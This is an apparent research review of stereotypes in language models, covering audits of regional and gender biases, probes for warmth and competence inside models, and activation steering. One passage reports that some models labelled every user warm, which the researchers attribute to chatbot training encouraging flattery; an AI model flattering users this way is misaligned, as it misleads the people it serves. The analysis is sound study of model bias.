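In *The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham carried out a much larger audit with simpler questions. Between March and May 2025, they used OpenAI's API to give GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million forced choices between places. The places were 197 countries, Brazilian and US states, British and American cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. The 311 questions ranged from which country was safer to which had better bread or smellier people. The researchers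 instructed the model to pick one place and answer with only its name.

The model answered the question for every pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose it neither time. If the answers were inconsistent, both places got zero. A country's score could run from −196 to 196. This score is a win rate on a different scale, with inconsistent answers counted as half a win, so it has the same limitations.

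On questions about people, the rankings often followed familiar hierarchies. When asked where people are smarter, the model placed all high-income countries, along with China and India, in the top group and most African countries in the bottom group. Within Brazil, it ranked São Paulo far above the poorer northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão. In the three cities, it tended to rank neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents higher for having beautiful people. The rankings were consistent when the questions asked about uglier, more ignorant or smellier people, so the model was not merely favouring certain names.

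The results also include mixed stereotypes. According to Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), ChatGPT rated Chicago smarter than all but 14 of the 91 American cities but among the ten least friendly.

The University of Oxford (2026) announced that ChatGPT "systematically favours wealthier, Western regions". Many of the maps look that way, but Kerche and colleagues did not correlate the rankings with income or any other statistic, and they describe their explanations as interpretive. In clear exceptions to the pattern, Iran came first for poetry, Costa Rica came first for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria did well for music.

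Two of the reliability checks are hard to interpret. When Kerche and colleagues repeated a question, the model gave the same answer 97% of the time. But they had set the temperature to only 0.1, so this shows that the rankings are repeatable, not that the model's preferences are strong. They also report that transitivity failed in every model they tested, so they compared every pair instead of inferring some results from others. They don't report how often it failed, though, and a few failures would matter much less than thousands.

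About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions about individuals, such as who was stupid, ugly, lazy or sexually promiscuous, and least common for questions about safety, work-life balance, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid the insulting questions. If so, the training suppressed the crudest judgements about people but had little effect on judgements about their societies. However, the 16% combines refusals with inconsistent answers, and position bias could explain some of the inconsistency.

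An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the study's method, telling Axios that research using forced choices and older models does not show how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI gave *The Telegraph* a similar reply and also said the newer product has additional safeguards.

The point about older models is weaker now, since GPT-5.4 also ranked people by region when Di and colleagues made it choose. The point about forced choices is stronger, and Kerche and colleagues partly concede it. They acknowledge that their format suppresses nuance, that they asked only in English and that ChatGPT keeps changing. When they asked ChatGPT an open question about the best country in the world, it replied at length that the answer depended on one's criteria, but every country it then named was high-income, and most were Western. An ordinary user may therefore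 get a more careful answer that still favours the same places.

### Sexual and gender minorities

Ostrow and Lopez compared models' answers with people's, then examined what the models wrote. The seven groups in their study were women, men, and nonbinary, bisexual, gay, lesbian and heterosexual people. Human participants reported that society sees heterosexual people as both warm and competent and nonbinary people as low on both. They placed women highest on warmth and men highest on competence.

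GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 gave broadly similar ratings. Gemini 1.5 differed in that it gave lower competence ratings to the groups it rated as warmer. With only seven groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the models' moderate agreement with people on warmth is weak evidence.

When Ostrow and Lopez asked for keywords, the models often gave more flattering ones than people did. People's most common words for nonbinary people were "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5's were "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". This suggests that the models had learned to describe a group politely while still rating it low. Gemini's words were less uniformly polite and included "confused" for bisexual people.

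Ostrow and Lopez then asked the models to describe a member of each group or tell stories about one. They counted words related to warmth and competence, and identified words that were unusually likely to appear for one group. These texts matched the human survey less closely than the ratings did. The groups' relative competence still roughly followed the survey, but for most groups the texts used more words about warmth than about competence.

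The content of the stories was more revealing. A man learning to climb became stronger and more confident, and women could heal others. Stories about minorities often centred on suffering. Villagers condemned a bisexual character as a deviant, and people whispered about a nonbinary one. A single story about prejudice isn't evidence of bias, since it can be sympathetic to the victim. The problem is that the models repeatedly wrote about prejudice when the prompt had asked only for a character. A scale of warmth and competence would largely miss this, because a character can be kind and capable but still be defined by what others have done to them.

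These three models are old, and Ostrow and Lopez had turned off Gemini's safety filter, which was blocking about a third of their prompts. But Le Jeune and colleagues tested newer models, and every one also generated associations that it classified as harmful when asked. Models and people broadly agreed on which associations were harmful, but the models overestimated harm related to gender and underestimated harm related to social and economic status. If they also underestimate the harm of regional stereotypes, which often concern wealth and occupation, a model asked to check its own writing could overlook many of them.

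### What counts as a decision

Ostrow and Lopez asked models how society views a group, which tests knowledge of stereotypes. Di and colleagues asked models for their own ratings, and Kerche and colleagues asked for their own comparisons. These two methods come closer to testing what a model will assert, although both prompts pushed it to answer. The stories show how models portray people when the prompt doesn't ask for a stereotype.

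Only Di and colleagues' paired choices resemble decisions, and five of their nine tasks ask for predictions instead. In the work tasks, the model was given only two people's regions and had to say which person was more likely to be a courier, a nurse or a lawyer. Being chosen is not always favourable, since all six models picked the person from Henan in at least 97% of comparisons for low-prestige jobs such as courier or cleaner. Di and colleagues averaged the results for low-, middle- and high-prestige jobs into a single work score, so a high score can mean that a model often picked people from a region as the likelier lawyers, cleaners or both.

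The other four tasks ask the model to select somebody for an exchange programme, a relationship, a project or a position of trust. These are better evidence about decisions, but the candidates were identical and the model could not decline. Both conditions matter. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, half of the models declined to guess when they could, and elite names gave no consistent advantage in detailed profiles. The larger differences in Di and colleagues' selection tasks also cannot show that models discriminate more than they stereotype, because the two halves of the study use different scales and the dialect experiments suggest that putting people side by side can enlarge a bias.

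Still, forced choices do occur in practice. An employer may ask a model to pick one of two finalists, or a university may ask it to fill one remaining place from several equally qualified applicants. If the model broke ties consistently, it would always favour applicants from the same regions. The harm would depend on how often the model faced near-ties, which none of these studies measured.

### Whether the stereotypes are accurate

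The correlation between competence ratings and GDP does not show that the models are just reporting facts, because GDP measures what a region produces rather than how able its people are. Richer regions may have better schools and attract skilled workers, so their residents might score higher on average on some tests of ability. But Di and colleagues did not compare the ratings with a direct measure of ability, which would be needed to show that the ratings were accurate.

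The ratings could also reflect reputation, since a model could learn from human writing to assume that high-status groups are competent. Fact and reputation are hard to separate here because both would produce a positive correlation with GDP.

Some evidence suggests that the competence models attribute to a region reflects its reputation, or simply its fame. Di and colleagues correlated competence with total GDP, which depends heavily on a region's population. Henan has a larger economy than Shanghai, but its average disposable income is little more than a third of Shanghai's. If the models were tracking living standards, competence should correlate more strongly with income than with total GDP, but the average correlation was 0.68 for income and 0.81 for GDP. The difference is modest and disappeared in some models, but it fits the idea that models associate competence with places that appear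 often in their training data.

The predictions about jobs show a similar pattern. People from regions with a larger GDP tended to be chosen more often for high-prestige jobs, with an average correlation of 0.77, and slightly more often for low-prestige ones (0.31). GPT-5.4 chose the person from Guangdong in 85% of comparisons for both kinds of job. It chose the person from Tibet in 3% of comparisons for low-prestige jobs and never for high-prestige ones. There is some reason to predict this, since many Tibetans farm or herd animals and the list of jobs included neither occupation. But a model that simply preferred well-known places would give similar answers. Census data on occupations could show how many of the predictions were right.

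The models' judgments of warmth are harder to defend as factual. Each of the six models chose the person from Henan as more trustworthy in at most 25% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. No official statistics measure the honesty of each region's residents, so the more likely source of these judgments is Henan's reputation.

Models may also be least accurate about the places they rank lowest. Kerche and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models less accurate on facts about countries with weaker economies. They prefer not to call the rankings in their study correct or incorrect, because they think the standards for judging them reflect who has had the power to describe the world. That is reasonable for "vibes", but it goes too far for questions with a measurable answer, such as which country has the higher murder rate. For such questions, checking the facts, as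 Khanna and colleagues did with earnings, is the best way to tell whether a model is describing an inequality or exaggerating it.

### From a regional average to a person

Even an accurate group average is a weak guide to an individual. Suppose an ability follows a bell curve in two regions, and the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations. If we pick one person at random from each region, the person from the higher-scoring region will be more able only 58% of the time. A model that always chose that person would give the region a 100% win rate but would be wrong 42% of the time.

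Evidence about the two people makes their regions matter even less. Suppose both get the same mark on an exam with a reliability of 0.9, which means that 90% of the variation in marks within a region comes from real differences in ability. The expected difference between them is then

(1 − reliability) × difference in averages = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations

The person from the higher-scoring region is now the more able one in about 53% of cases, barely better than chance. In the university task, the prompt specified that the two students had the same individual ability and exam performance. The regional average therefore gave no further information about them, and choosing by region was a mistake even if the stereotype was true.

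Because 53% is more than half, an organisation making thousands of decisions would benefit slightly from using the region if the averages were accurate, but nobody has shown that they are for these models. A rule based on region would also make the same people lose every close contest, instead of spreading the errors evenly as a coin toss would. If those contests are for university places and good jobs, the rule will help to preserve the regional differences that were supposed to justify it.

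## Finding warmth and competence inside the model

A language model computes its answers from its activations, so if it consistently picks nurses over lawyers as the warmer group, something in those activations must separate the two. The form of this information is less clear. The model may place every group on a single scale, or it may work out each answer from separate facts about the two groups. To look for a scale, researchers train a probe to predict each group's fitted score from the activations.

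An earlier paper, *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2021), drew warmth and competence axes through word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. It did this by contrasting the average vector of words such as "friendly" with that of words such as "dishonest". The axes put 85% to 86% of 3,159 new words on the correct side. *Profiling Bias in LLMs* (Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to contextual vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence. Across twelve models, accuracy reached 83% for warmth and 84% for competence. Most of the models associated women's names with warmth and men's with competence.

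### Training a probe

For a single attention head, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt that names a group, and record the head's output. In Llama 3.3 70B, each head outputs 128 numbers for every token, and researchers often average these over the prompt.
2. Do the same for every group, which gives 128 numbers and one fitted score per group.
3. Set some groups aside, and use the rest to find weights that turn the 128 numbers into the score.
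4. Predict the scores of the groups set aside, and correlate the predictions with the fitted scores.

The predicted score is a weighted sum of the head's numbers, h₁ to h₁₂₈:

ŷ = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈

Ridge regression, a common way to find the weights, minimises

Σ (u − ŷ)² + λ (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₂₈²)

where u is a group's fitted score and the sum runs over the training groups. The first part penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises large weights. If λ is zero, the probe can exploit any coincidence in the training groups, and a larger λ makes this harder. The weights also define a direction in the activations along which the predicted score rises, and researchers can later use it to steer the model.

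In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) show how to test such a probe. They had three small models write statements from the perspectives of 552 American politicians, and trained a probe on each attention head to predict where a politician's voting record falls on a liberal–conservative scale. They fitted the probes to half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. In Llama-2-7b-chat, predictions from the best of 1,024 heads had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the politicians' actual positions. Non-linear probes did no better, which suggests that the model represents the scale linearly.

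Kim and colleagues also checked that the probes could not fit arbitrary scores. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. When they replaced each score with a rapidly oscillating function of it, the best heads reached only about 0.5. They then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 400 news outlets. The averaged predictions of the 32 best heads in Llama-2-7b-chat correlated at 0.80 with expert ratings of the outlets' political slant, so the probes had not just memorised the politicians.

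### The heads that SCoUT identified

For SCoUT, Wu and colleagues gave the model a prompt with the name of a group and a short description of warmth or competence. They averaged each head's output over the prompt, trained a ridge probe on each average, and ranked the heads by how well their probes' predictions correlated with the fitted scores.

They then tested the 20 best heads for each dimension on descriptive words that people had rated for warmth and competence. They put each word into a sentence such as "The person is known as friendly by others" and compared the average predictions for the 25 highest-rated and 25 lowest-rated words. They made the same comparison for the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated groups.

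| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for the best head | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Average correlation for the top 1% of heads | 0.728 | 0.794 |
| Gap between high and low groups | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Gap between high and low words | 0.081 | 0.038 |

The strongest heads were mostly in the upper-middle layers. Competence separated the groups better, and warmth separated the words better.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry arises because writers often mention a group's status, such as its profession or social class, alongside its abilities, so a model can learn to link competence to the group itself. In their view, warmth depends more on the situation, so writers have to state it more directly, and a model learns it from the descriptive words. They did not examine the training text, so this is a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that words for warmth are easier to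 tell apart, because "kind" and "cruel" differ more obviously in how favourable they are than "decisive" and "unsure" do.

### How much could be memorisation or chance

SCoUT's correlations are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't mention holding out any groups when training the probes, although they did hold out pairs when testing the fitted scores. They say the test on descriptive words shows generalisation beyond the "training groups", which suggests that they trained the probes on all 98 groups.

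With 128 numbers per head and only 98 groups, a probe has more weights to adjust than scores to match. Without a penalty, it can nearly always fit its training data perfectly, even if the scores are random. The published correlations are below 1, so the probes must have had a substantial penalty or a held-out test that the paper doesn't mention.

A penalty alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a head's 128 numbers are noise, unrelated to each other or to the groups. Even with an extremely strong penalty, the probe's predictions for its own training groups would correlate with their scores at about 0.75 on average. The best of 5,120 such heads, the number in Llama 3.3 70B, would reach about 0.85. Real activations vary less than this noise because many of the numbers rise and fall together, so a probe can memorise less. The calculation therefore doesn't show that SCoUT's result is noise,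 but if its correlations of 0.83 and 0.90 were measured on training groups, they would be much weaker evidence than they appear.

If the correlations came from held-out groups, they would be far above chance. Correlations between 98 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The largest of 5,120 independent draws is typically about 3.7 standard deviations above zero, so if every head were uninformative, the best would still reach nearly 0.4, and the top 1% would average about 0.27. For the 1,024 heads and 552 politicians in the study by Kim and colleagues, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.14, close to the 0.15 they found with shuffled scores.

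The concentration of the best heads in the upper-middle layers does not rule out noise either, because some layers make memorising easier than others. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared two layers of ELMo, an early language model. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were also better at learning meaningless labels from it. When Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on meaningless labels, the second layer scored higher.

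The descriptive words test the probes on new material, because the probes were fitted only to groups. The probes predicted higher scores for high-rated words than for low-rated ones, but the gaps were tiny, at 0.125 for competence and 0.087 for warmth, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1. For comparison, if the groups' scores follow a bell curve, the ten highest and ten lowest of the 98 groups differ by about 3.5 points on average.

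A strong penalty could explain this, since it pulls every prediction towards the average without necessarily changing the order. The size of the gaps would then depend on the penalty, and the warmth and competence gaps would be on different scales. Dividing the word gap by the group gap for the same dimension corrects for most of this. The result is 93% for warmth and 30% for competence, so the asymmetry probably isn't just due to a difference in scale. It could also arise if the probes memorised the groups' competence scores more thoroughly than their warmth scores.

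### Controls that would settle it

The most important control is to hold out whole groups. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, trains its probes on 80% of the data and tests them on the remaining 20%. With SCoUT's list, closely related entries would have to stay on the same side of the split. If "gay people" is in the training set and "homosexuals" is in the test set, a probe can get the second right because it means the same as the first. Researchers also have to choose the best heads using only the training groups, because choosing them on the test groups brings back the problem of searching thousands of heads.

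Another control is to shuffle the 98 scores randomly among the groups and repeat the entire procedure, including the search for the best head. If the best correlation with shuffled scores is close to 0.83, the original figure means little. Repeating the shuffle and search several hundred times shows how often chance alone would match the original correlation.

This idea comes from the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech. A linear probe learned these meaningless labels with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the real ones. A more flexible probe did almost as well on the meaningless labels (92.8%) as on the real ones (97.3%), so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the language model. These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes, but they also show that even linear probes can memorise a great deal.

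Even with both controls, a probe may be measuring a general good–bad direction rather than warmth in particular, since warm groups are usually also well liked. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found such a direction in Llama models. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposites. The top three dimensions explained over 45% of the axes' variation in a small Llama model and over 33% in a large one, compared with about 9% expected if the axes were unrelated. The most important dimension corresponded closely to good versus bad. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer.

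To check for this, a researcher can give each group a good–bad score in the same way and compute how well the probe predicts warmth once that score is held constant. If p is the probe's prediction, w the warmth score and g the good–bad score, the remaining correlation is

(r_pw − r_pg · r_wg) / √((1 − r_pg²)(1 − r_wg²))

where r_pw is the correlation between p and w, and so on. Suppose the probe's predictions correlate with warmth at 0.80. If they correlate with the good–bad score at 0.90, and warmth does so at 0.85, only 0.15 remains, and the probe is mostly measuring approval. If those two correlations are 0.50 and 0.60, 0.72 remains. Groups with mixed stereotypes are especially useful here, because a probe for approval cannot rate CEOs as both cold and competent.

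Because the prompt described warmth or competence, the probes may have picked up information that the model represents only when the subject comes up. Collecting activations from prompts that just mention a group would show whether the model also represents the scale when processing ordinary text.

### How a model represents its user

Deas and McKeown, who studied a model's impression of its user, trained their probes on far more data than Wu and colleagues did. They combined 131 traits related to warmth with 104 related to competence and had each of three models write ten messages for every combination, or 274,830 messages per model. One message for "caring, unintelligent" was a badly spelt request for help with a laptop. Four researchers compared pairs of messages, and their judgments mostly matched the intended traits, though more so for warmth than for competence.

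The probes used each layer's activations to classify messages as warm or cold, and as competent or incompetent. Deas and McKeown split the messages into five parts and tested probes on each part after training them on the other four. The table compares the probes with the models' own answers. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| How the impression was obtained | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
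| Asking "What is your impression of me?" | 48–52% | 52–57% |
| Asking about the author of the text | 62–81% | 60–65% |
| Probe | 80–90% | 75–85% |

When prompted in the first person, Llama-3.2-1B labeled every writer warm. Deas and McKeown suspect that chatbot training encourages such flattery, but their evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-8B labeled 96% of writers warm with chatbot training but only 48% without it. Yet all three models labeled over 99% of writers competent even without that training.

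The probes could also have succeeded by relying on individual words. To check, Deas and McKeown trained classifiers based only on which words a message contained. The probes beat these classifiers in most layers, and did best around or before the middle of the model. The word-based classifiers scored nearly 20 points higher on warmth than on competence, which fits the idea that warmth shows more in a writer's choice of words.

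On 2,000 real messages to chatbots, the warmth and competence predictions had a weak negative correlation, between −0.12 and −0.27. This is good evidence that the two probes were not both measuring general approval. SCoUT's probes could be tested the same way.

Deas and McKeown then had a larger Llama model rate the quality of the models' replies to the real messages from 1 to 9. Replies to messages that the probe classed as warm scored 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than replies to cold ones. For competence, the difference was 0.1 to 0.5 points. The warmth and competence predictions were both still linked to reply quality in all three models after adjusting for the length of the message and the reply.

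The models also used more hedging words, which express uncertainty, when the probe predicted low competence. In the adjusted analysis, moving the probe's prediction from certainly incompetent to certainly competent lowered the expected number of hedging words by half to two thirds. The unadjusted averages differed much less, by 5% to 29%, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Warmth had no consistent link with hedging.

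None of this shows that a model's impression of a user changes its reply. A vague, irritable question may be harder to answer well, whatever the model infers about the person who wrote it. The larger model that rated the replies may also have given higher ratings because the conversation was polite. Deas and McKeown did not test these possibilities by altering the activations, which would have distinguished between them.

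The same caution applies to their results on African American Language. Besides the texts with matching content, they tested 400 tweets with Llama-3.1-8B. The more closely a tweet resembled African American Language, the lower the predicted warmth (correlation −0.32) and competence (−0.52). But the tweets also differed in subject and tone, so the matched texts are better evidence. Those texts showed a much clearer difference for competence than for warmth.

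The training messages may explain part of the difference. When told to write as incompetent users, the models used more slang and informal spellings, such as "gonna", which Deas and McKeown point out overlap with African American Language. A probe trained on these messages would therefore tend to score the dialect low on competence. Those scores would still reveal a stereotype, because the models themselves associated these features with incompetence, but they would not show that the models treat speakers of the dialect as incompetent.

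### Why a readable scale may go unused

A probe can mislead in both directions, and when it finds little, the reason may be the texts rather than the model. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) measured how often a probe correctly ranks a random pair of texts, one from each of two groups. Probes were almost perfect on sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but on realistic text, where most sentences don't indicate a group, they ranked only 55% to 75% of pairs correctly.

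Simple arithmetic explains much of this drop. Suppose 30% of the texts contain a clue to the group. Both texts have one in 9% of pairs, and only one does in another 42%. A perfect probe can rank all of these pairs correctly if it gives texts without a clue a middling score. In the remaining 49%, it has to guess and is right half the time, so its best possible result is 9% + 42% + 24.5%, or 75.5%. With a small sample, a weaker probe could easily look no better than chance. Hai and Li argue that researchers should then call the test underpowered instead of calling the model unbiased.

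Even if a probe finds a scale, the model may not use it. A model's activations contain many facts about a group, and a probe can combine facts that the model never combines. When a model processes the word "nurses", it may represent that nurses work in hospitals, look after patients and are mostly women. A probe trained on warmth scores can accurately predict the score for nurses from these facts, even if the model has no separate representation of warmth. Activations can also contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers ignore (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

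Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested how far a probe and a model rely on the same information. They used a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B will answer "true" or "false" to a factual statement. They split the model's activations into 16,384 simpler components, called features, and ranked these twice, once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how strongly they affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

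Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap was smaller: features from both lists changed 12% of answers, and probe-only features changed 8.5%. The features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore had some influence on the model, but a feature's importance to the probe was a poor guide to its importance to the model.

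*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects changed the model's answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activations for those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. If stereotypes work similarly, the heads with the highest correlations in SCoUT may not be the ones that most affect what the model writes about nurses or lawyers. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the writing changes.

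## Steering a model along a warmth or competence direction

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method for pushing a model's activations along a scale while it writes, with the aim of making its answers more truthful. Kim and colleagues adapted the method to make models write from a more liberal or conservative perspective, and Wu and colleagues adapted it again for the last stage of SCoUT.

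### The procedure

1. Train a probe on every attention head, and select the heads whose probes predict best.
2. Choose a direction for each selected head, usually its probe's weights.
3. Give the model a writing task. At each token it generates, add the direction, multiplied by the steering strength α, to the head's output.
4. Repeat the task at several strengths, including zero, and score the texts.

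Wu and colleagues write the third step as

x′ = x + αw

where x is the list of numbers that the head outputs, w is the list of the probe's weights, and x′ is what the rest of the model receives. If a head had only two outputs, 0.5 and −0.2, with weights of 0.03 and −0.01, an α of 30 would change the outputs to 1.4 and −0.5. A positive α pushes towards more warmth and a negative α towards less.

Studies vary widely in how many heads they steer. Li and colleagues steered 48 of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B and got better results than from steering all of them. Kim and colleagues tried between 16 and 96 heads and found that steering more heads had a stronger effect. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) steered 256 heads, a quarter of the total, in a newer Llama model and shifted its answers to a political questionnaire across all 11 wordings of the prompt.

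The probe's weights may not be the best steering direction. Li and colleagues compared them with a simpler direction, the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones, and tuned α separately for each.

| Direction | Score for true and informative answers |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe's weights | 34.8% |
| Difference between averages | 42.3% |

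The probe's weights gave barely a third of the improvement that the difference between averages did, possibly because a probe can use small but consistent differences that help it tell two cases apart but aren't the main way the activations differ. Wu and colleagues used the probe's weights. For warmth, the alternative would be the average activation for the warmest groups minus the average for the coldest.

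The layer a head is in also matters. Kim and colleagues found that steering the early to middle layers changed a text's political slant, but steering the middle to last layers had almost no effect. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) steered a whole layer of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The probe was most accurate at the deepest layer, but Tam steered layer 18 of 32 so that later layers could act on the change. SCoUT's best heads were mostly in the upper-middle layers, so some of them may be easy to read but come too late to have much influence on the text. Researchers could check this by steering a few heads at a time and ranking them by their effect.

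### Why the same push cannot target a group gap

The formula adds the same amount whether the model is writing about nurses or lawyers. If ŷ is the warmth score that a head's probe predicts for a group, the prediction after steering is

b + w · (x + αw) = ŷ + α‖w‖²

where w · x multiplies each output by its weight and adds up the results, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The added term doesn't depend on the group. If the probe predicts 1.5 for nurses and −0.5 for lawyers, and steering adds 1, the predictions become 2.5 and 0.5, which are still two points apart. Later layers may respond more to the push for one group than for another, so the group gap in the finished text can still change, but the method does nothing to make it smaller.

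A different operation does remove the gap in the prediction. Researchers can subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

The probe then predicts b for every group, but the model may still treat the groups differently. When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model's description of Bernie Sanders became a neutral biography, but the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with a conservative argument about patient care. Tam suggests that the remaining slant may be spread through the weights, involve more than one direction, or re-emerge in later layers.

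### Choosing the strength

Steering strengths from different studies are often in different units. Li and colleagues multiply the push by σ, the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction:

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the direction. Their α therefore counts standard deviations, and their chosen value of 15 moves the selected heads far outside their normal range. Kim and colleagues also include σ, but Wu and colleagues leave it out, so an α of 30 means something different in the two studies. Tam instead set the push at 15% to 30% of the overall size of the activation.

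Without σ, the effect of α depends on the size of the probe's weights. A heavier penalty in training makes the weights smaller and the steering weaker. A more meaningful unit is α‖w‖², the amount by which steering raises the probe's prediction. If ‖w‖² were 0.01, an α of 30 would raise a head's predicted warmth by 0.3 points on SCoUT's standardised scale. If it were 0.1, the same α would raise it by 3 points, more than the distance from the average group to the warmest one. Wu and colleagues don't report the size of the weights, so readers can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

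*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers mostly choose the steering strength, α, by trial and error. Steering has no effect when α is too small and damages the text when it is too large. Li and colleagues found that the score for true and informative answers rose with α and then fell, because the model increasingly replied "I have no comment", which is truthful but uninformative. Kim and colleagues stopped at a strength of 30 in each direction because stronger steering produced incoherent or incomplete texts.

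Steering can damage a model well before its text becomes unreadable. Li and colleagues measured how well a steered model predicts ordinary web text. For Vicuna, another small model, steering raised the score for true and informative answers from 51.5% to 74.0%, but it also raised the prediction error from 2.63 to 3.36. That increase is equivalent to going from choosing among 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among 29.

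Steered text can be readable but false. The model attributed an invented quotation and cost estimate for Medicare for All to a real Republican congressman, even at the weakest steering strength Tam tried. A small model might make up some of these details without steering, though. Tam's examples don't include unsteered completions, and the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the partisan direction.

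Two studies give explicit rules for choosing the strength. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looks for the largest change in behaviour that keeps the loss on tests of other abilities within a limit. It uses the pessimistic end of the margin of error for these tests, so that a noisy result can't hide damage. Later tests can't change the selected strength. Otherwise, researchers could adjust α until one set of texts looked right and then report the same texts as evidence. Wu and colleagues used strengths of 50 for their examples and 30 for their numerical test, without explaining either choice.

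### Scoring warmth and competence in a text

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each essay on a seven-point scale for political slant, which is easier to score than warmth or competence. They first compared its ratings of a sample with those of ten people, chosen to balance Democrats, Republicans and independents, and the agreement was 0.91 out of 1.

Wu and colleagues used a classifier from *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) that labels each sentence as communal (social or service-oriented) or agentic (achievement-oriented). To train it, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies in both styles and had people check the labels. The classifier labeled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 46.65% for counting words from a list and 52.28% for a classifier of positive and negative sentiment. Neither of these alternatives did better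 than always answering "agentic".

The communal score is an imperfect measure of warmth because it comes from only two labels, communal and agentic, whose percentages always add up to 100. Suppose a review has six communal sentences and four agentic ones, for a communal score of 60%. If steering deletes three of the agentic sentences and adds nothing, the score rises to 86%, although the review contains no more warmth. A higher communal score can therefore mean more warmth, less emphasis on achievement, or both. The classifier also learned from two flattering ways of describing people, so it has no good label for a sentence such as "She humiliates students who ask questions". It doesn't measure honesty either, which is part of warmth in the stereotype content model.

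*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) addresses some of these problems with a newer dataset of 1,633 pairs, each consisting of a sentence and a person or group it mentions. For each pair, four to seven people rated the trustworthiness, sociability and competence that the sentence attributed to the target, from −3 to 3. Naming the target separates the warmth attributed to it from the writer's tone. The separate ratings can also capture sentences that describe someone as cold but competent. For example, one post calls Hillary Clinton a liar and a cheat, but its competence rating was slightly positive.

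Competence was difficult to judge from a sentence, both for the annotators and for GPT-4o. Agreement between annotators was 0.30 for competence, compared with 0.50 for sociability and 0.60 for trustworthiness, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| | Trustworthiness | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o matches the human rating | 43% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o is within one point of it | 91% | 92% | 80% |
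| Always giving the commonest rating is within one point | 58% | 67% | 60% |

Averaging over many texts will cancel most random errors, but not errors that steering itself causes, for instance if steering adds exclamation marks and the scorer mistakes them for sociability. Ayesh and colleagues found that competence correlated at 0.67 with trustworthiness and 0.68 with sociability, so a scorer could do fairly well on both warmth and competence by measuring general approval. Most of the sentences are posts about three American politicians, so anyone scoring professor reviews would need to check the scorer on reviews first.

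Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, take a different approach that needs no labels. They have GPT-2, an early language model, compute how probable a text is after phrases such as "The friend said" and after phrases such as "The enemy said":

warmth = log (probability after warm speakers / probability after cold speakers)

This measure captures how warm the speaker sounds. In a review of a professor, the speaker is the student, who may sound friendly while describing the professor as cold. The measure is therefore better for checking whether steering changed the tone of the writing than for scoring the person described.

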